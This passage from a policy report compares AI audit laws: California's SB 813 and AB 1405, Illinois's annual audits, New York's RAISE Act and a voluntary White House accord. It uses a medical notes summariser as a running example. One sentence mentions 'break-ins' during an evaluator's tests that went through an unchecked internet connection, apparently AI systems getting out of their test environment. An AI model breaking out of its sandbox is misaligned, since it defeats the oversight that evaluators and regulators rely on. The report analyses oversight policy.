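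SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a title for auditors, "independent verification organisation". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply for the title, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose it. Applicants have to describe their qualifications and methods and provide supporting documents. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts and can handle conflicts of interest.

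An organisation with the title may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. It should also be independent of that company in its operations and management. More than 100 researchers set out similar conditions in September, but they also wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. SB 813 requires the agency to ensure that financial relationships do not influence an auditor's judgement, but it has no general ban on other business.

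AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether a company's internal controls meet state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public register may offer or conduct such audits from 1 January 2029. They must turn down an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. They must not punish employees who report wrongdoing, and members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

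This test is stricter than SB 813's and could exclude a firm with commercial ties like Accenture's to Anthropic, if the firm's work counted as an audit under the law. Much would depend on what the agency considers reasonable. An earlier version was easier to apply because it barred auditors from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from working for the audited company for 12 months afterwards. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the final independence rules if they meet certain requirements, presumably because they already follow their own profession's rules.

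| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company hire an auditor? | No | No, but from 2029 anyone it hires for such an audit must be on the register |
| Who chooses and pays? | The company may do both | Normally the company |
| What must the auditor show? | Expertise, sound methods and control of conflicts of interest | The information the register requires, and a signed statement that it followed the law |
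| Who receives the findings? | The law does not say | The audited company |
| What do others learn? | The auditor's methods and any changes to its governance or funding, in a yearly report to the agency and the legislature | Information about the auditor, on a public website |

Neither law requires a company to publish an auditor's findings. The clinic could look up whether the developer's auditor was on the register, but not whether the developer had passed the audit. If the auditor found that the developer had skipped half of its promised tests, the clinic would learn this only if somebody chose to publish the report or another law required publication.

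California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor could compare the published framework with the developer's records, which Apollo and its colleagues at OpenAI cannot do under their present tasks.

### Audits without a duty to audit

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 in August. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need an outside check before deciding who may carry it out. It also complained that applicants need no minimum experience or accreditation from a recognised body, so the state's title might lend credibility to weak auditors.

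The second complaint is hard to dismiss, although the agency could still set strict criteria before 2028. The argument about timing is less convincing. Evaluators are scarce, and a state that defined the duty to audit before building up a group of auditors might have too few people to do the work. The duty would be easier to meet if California first built up a group of reliable auditors.

The alliance's most interesting objection is that lawsuits could push companies into buying audits that the law calls voluntary. SB 813 says that an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to a case about harm from AI but does not decide it. Suppose a patient has a severe reaction to penicillin after the summariser leaves out the allergy, and sues the notes company. The company could show the court that it had an audit. A competitor without one might worry that a court would hold this against it, and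 so buy an audit for protection.

Lawmakers had considered giving companies much more protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured patient proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final rule weakens that incentive because a court can ask how good the audit was. The alliance wrote its letter before the last amendments, but this rule remained in the law.

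The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation that supported both bills, regards them as complementary. They are in one respect, since SB 813 addresses competence and AB 1405 addresses conduct. But the registration rule starts a year after the agency's deadline for the criteria, so customers will have to check an auditor's conflicts of interest themselves until 2029.

### Illinois, New York and Congress

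Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would give auditors a regular reason to return, which METR wanted for its own risk assessments. Developers would also lose one of their most useful powers under a voluntary arrangement, the power to refuse another audit after a bad result.

New York relies more on disclosure. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The reporting rule could have alerted the state sooner to some of the break-ins during Irregular's tests, if the developers had noticed them. It would not have revealed an open internet connection that nobody had checked.

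The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled, although California's governor and major AI companies were asking for national standards. It expected other states to follow California in 2027. A developer may then face several sets of audit rules. SB 813 is meant to limit the extra work by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared under similar rules elsewhere.

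### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is voluntary and has no legal force, so it could not fill the gap left by Congress. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

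A company's board can act on an auditor's warning faster than a legislature can pass a law, so the combination could be useful. The accord also covers Meta, which refused to sign the European code. But if a signatory dismissed its auditor after a critical report, no regulator could use the accord to fine the company or make it hire another auditor. California could at least remove a dishonest auditor from its register, though it could not make the developer hire a trustworthy replacement.

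The accord may matter more as a public promise. OpenAI linked its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to the accord, and critics can now compare what each company does with what it signed. This pressure is weak, since Altman publicly promised employee-like access and OpenAI still offered its assessors much less.

### The notes company under these rules

The notes company does not yet know whether its product will count as high-risk in Europe. It probably will if the authorities treat the summariser as medical software that needs an outside check before sale. That depends largely on whether the company intends doctors to use the summaries for diagnosis and treatment. The table shows what each answer would mean.

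| Situation | Who must act | What they must share | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summariser is not high-risk | The developer | General documentation about the model | Test results and advance notice of updates |
| The summariser is high-risk | The notes company, with help from the developer and any guardrail seller that is not exempt | Whatever the company needs to comply, under a written agreement | A clear list of what that includes |
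| A clinic uses it for emergency triage | The clinic, with help from the notes company | Technical documentation, known failures, access for tests | All of this help, if the notes company has excluded high-risk uses |

If the summariser is high-risk as a medical product, the written agreement becomes compulsory only in August 2028. The notes company would be wise to negotiate earlier, when it chooses or renews its model. It could ask for 30 days' notice of updates, access to the old version during that time and a named contact for urgent faults. It could then run automated tests in the first week and have doctors read a sample of summaries in the other three. The developer may refuse, since a small customer has little bargaining power, but after the deadline the developer will have to agree to whatever the company needs for compliance.

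An annual audit of the developer, of the kind Illinois provides for, would instead help show whether the developer keeps its promises. Suppose it has promised to test every update for omitted facts before release. The auditor visits in January 2028 and finds that it has done so. In March, the developer is in a hurry and skips the test. The auditor might discover this the following January, ten months after the clinic started using the untested version. The prospect of discovery might make the developer more careful, but the audit would not warn the clinic in time.

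Such an audit would also not cover anything the notes company adds to the model, so the company would still have to test the complete summariser itself. A careful clinic would ask to see the results.

### Who should have the duties?

The case for placing duties on developers is that they know the model and can fix a problem once for every product that uses it. Regulators would also have far fewer companies to supervise. But a developer that knows little about a particular hospital could meet every duty in good faith and still miss the error that harms a patient.

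Integrators and deployers know their setting better than the developer does, and the law can place stricter duties on them where the danger is greater. The EU largely takes this approach with high-risk systems. But integrators and deployers cannot inspect the model, and they may be too small to demand answers from its developer. A rule that applies only to them could even backfire by letting the developer do less.

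Most of the proposals therefore give duties to both developers and deployers. Even the Business Software Alliance, which opposes California's audit framework, would require both to manage the risks and assess the impact of high-risk AI systems, each according to its role. It differs from supporters of audits mainly in wanting companies to assess themselves. Self-assessment is cheaper, but it doesn't help a clinic that has no reason to trust the company's assessment.

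Cost matters most for small firms. If compliance cost a hypothetical 60,000 euros a year, a notes company with sales of 600,000 euros would spend a tenth of its revenue on it, while the expense would be negligible for a developer with sales of 10 billion. The smallest companies might leave the market or avoid medical uses, and the clinic would have fewer products to choose from.

The EU lets small companies use a simplified template for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Omnibus extended this relief to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros. The relief applies to paperwork, but it would be dangerous to extend it to tests, because a patient who gets the wrong drug through a software error is harmed just as much when the software company is small.

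Standard documents could save everybody work. If 500 integrators each send a developer 40 questions, and each answer takes half an hour, the developer spends 10,000 hours answering them. If 36 of the 40 questions are the same for everyone, the developer can answer those once in public and spend about 1,000 hours on the rest. The notes company would also have the public answers before it signed a contract, when it could still choose another model.

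A reasonable division of duties would require the developer to disclose known weaknesses and announce changes, and the integrator to test the finished product. Compulsory outside audits would apply first to the largest developers, because they can afford them and many products depend on their models. A small company with a high-risk product might also need an outside check, but its auditor could rely on the developer's audit for the model and examine only what the company had added. This would work only if the auditor could read the developer's audit findings, and neither of California's two laws guarantees that access.
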